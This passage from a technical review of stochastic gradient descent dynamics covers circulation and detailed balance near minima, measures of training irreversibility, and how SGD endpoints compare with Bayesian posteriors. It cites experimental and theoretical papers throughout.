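*Machine learning in and out of equilibrium* (Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test. It measured the average area that pairs of weights sweep out per step, which in the linear theory equals an entry of R. The test used two networks, one with seven parameters that fitted a curve to 200 points, and a linear classifier with 490 weights trained on MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. Over 10 million to 100 million steps, the measured areas closely matched the predictions, both for independent minibatches and for shuffled epochs.

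This is strong evidence that minibatch noise can cause circulation near a minimum, at least in tiny models with very small steps. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) likewise finds that SGD generally breaks detailed balance in linear networks, though it holds exactly in a limit where the weights fluctuate equally in all directions.

In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) continued training a ResNet-18 image classifier on ImageNet after its performance converged. They tracked the position and velocity of its parameters along two Hessian eigenvectors whose eigenvalues differed by a factor of about six. The motion covered both directions about equally, as expected if the noise is proportional to the Hessian. This is evidence that the potential differs from the loss, but noise of that form commutes with the Hessian and so produces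 no circulation among the parameters themselves.

They did see noisy clockwise rotation when they plotted velocity against position. But bounded motion tends to turn clockwise in such a plot, because position increases while velocity is positive and decreases while it is negative. A mass on a spring does the same in thermal equilibrium. In their model, this rotation requires momentum but not a mismatch between noise and curvature. They expect the paths in real networks to fill a region instead of closing into limit cycles, because different directions oscillate at unrelated frequencies.

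In the same study, five pretrained networks kept moving away from their starting points during ten more epochs of training, and the squared distance grew as a power of the number of steps. The squared distance would level off in a stationary state with finite spread, so these networks had probably not reached one.

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a November 2026 review by Huang and Deng, still describes the optimizer as orbiting after the loss has stabilised, but the papers it cites for circulating flows date from 2017 to 2021. The measurements described here establish circulation in very small models but don't settle whether it occurs in large ones.

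### Discretization and time reversal

Training can be irreversible without circulating. Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, compare four measures of irreversibility for an update θ → θ − ηU(θ):

- the gap between one step and the exact flow
- the gap between one step and two half-size steps
- the failure of a backward step to undo a forward step
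- the entropy production, which compares the probability of a move with that of its reverse after adding a tiny amount of artificial noise

On the loss λθ²/2, for example, a forward step followed by a backward step multiplies θ by (1 − ηλ)(1 + ηλ) = 1 − η²λ². At ηλ = 0.1, the two steps take θ from 1 to 0.99.

If U has a symmetric Jacobian, each measure, suitably scaled, gives the potential (η/4)‖U‖² to leading order. For GD this is the finite-step penalty of Barrett and Dherin, which therefore also measures how strongly a step breaks time-reversal symmetry. The link is less direct for entropy production. If the added noise has variance 2τη per step, entropy is produced at a rate of about ‖∇L‖²/τ per unit of time, which does not vanish as the step size goes to zero. This rate measures the loss dissipated as heat during descent, as in any system that relaxes to equilibrium.

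Ziyin and colleagues checked the agreement numerically on a quadratic loss, where the four measures coincided at small step sizes and differed at larger ones. In another experiment, they used Adam to train a two-layer transformer to reverse sequences of 16 tokens. After 1,000 steps, they multiplied the step size by 5, divided it by 5 or left it unchanged, and recorded the squared length of each update divided by the step size. Larger step sizes gave a smaller ratio in the transformer but a larger one in linear regression.

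They attribute the transformer result to the penalty, which pushes training towards regions where updates are small. That is plausible, but the theorem may not apply, because Adam's update generally lacks a symmetric Jacobian. The experiment recorded only the size of the updates, so it does not test for stationary circulation. The two effects can occur separately. Isotropic noise produces no current in the SDE even though finite steps are irreversible, while noise whose covariance does not commute with H produces a current even in continuous time.

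### Reading the endpoint

With a constant step size, the endpoint of SGD is random. On a quadratic loss with constant noise, the distribution of endpoints is centred on the minimum, whether or not there is circulation. If the noise varies with the parameters, the peak of the distribution moves away from the minimum. With one parameter, the peak is where L′ = −D′, on the side of the minimum with less noise, where L is the loss and D is the diffusion coefficient of the noise.

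Shuffling the data also moves the centre of the fluctuations, through the finite-step penalty. But in the seven-parameter network of Adhikari and colleagues, shuffling made the fluctuations about a hundred times smaller, so runs ended closer to the minimum on average. Lowering the step size at the end of training also shrinks the fluctuations, which makes it more reasonable to treat the endpoint as near a minimum.

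This reading can fail completely when steps are large, as the title of *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) indicates. Suppose the curvature times the step size is 0.9 on half the batches and −1.1 on the other half. The average loss has a maximum at zero, but two steps, one on each kind of batch, multiply the distance from zero by 0.1 × 2.1 = 0.21, so a typical run converges to the maximum.

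Treating the endpoint as a sample from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of parameters that remain plausible given the data, requires the endpoint's distribution to match that posterior. Suppose L is the average negative log-likelihood of N examples and the prior is uniform. The posterior is then proportional to exp(−NL), with covariance H⁻¹/N near the minimum, so it is wider in flat directions than in steep ones. When the model's probabilities are correct, the gradient covariance at the minimum is approximately proportional to H, and SGD then spreads equally in all directions. No step size or batch size can make the two distributions match unless all the curvatures are equal. The spread among repeated runs would therefore understate the uncertainty in flat directions relative to steep ones.

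Chaudhari and Soatto describe SGD as variational inference with a uniform prior, but with Φ in place of the training loss. SGD may also never reach some regions that the posterior includes, and *Almost Bayesian* (2025) gives this as the reason SGD's solutions concentrate more heavily in certain areas.

Sampling from the posterior therefore requires a deliberate change to the algorithm. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds isotropic Gaussian noise with a variance of order η per step. When the steps are small, this noise dominates the minibatch noise, which has a variance of order η². Adhikari and colleagues propose a version that uses shuffled epochs and corrects for the finite-step penalty. For a three-parameter regression with a known posterior, they calculate that the new version's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior falls as η⁶, compared with η² for the standard method.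 Without the correction, their version is only marginally better than the standard one.
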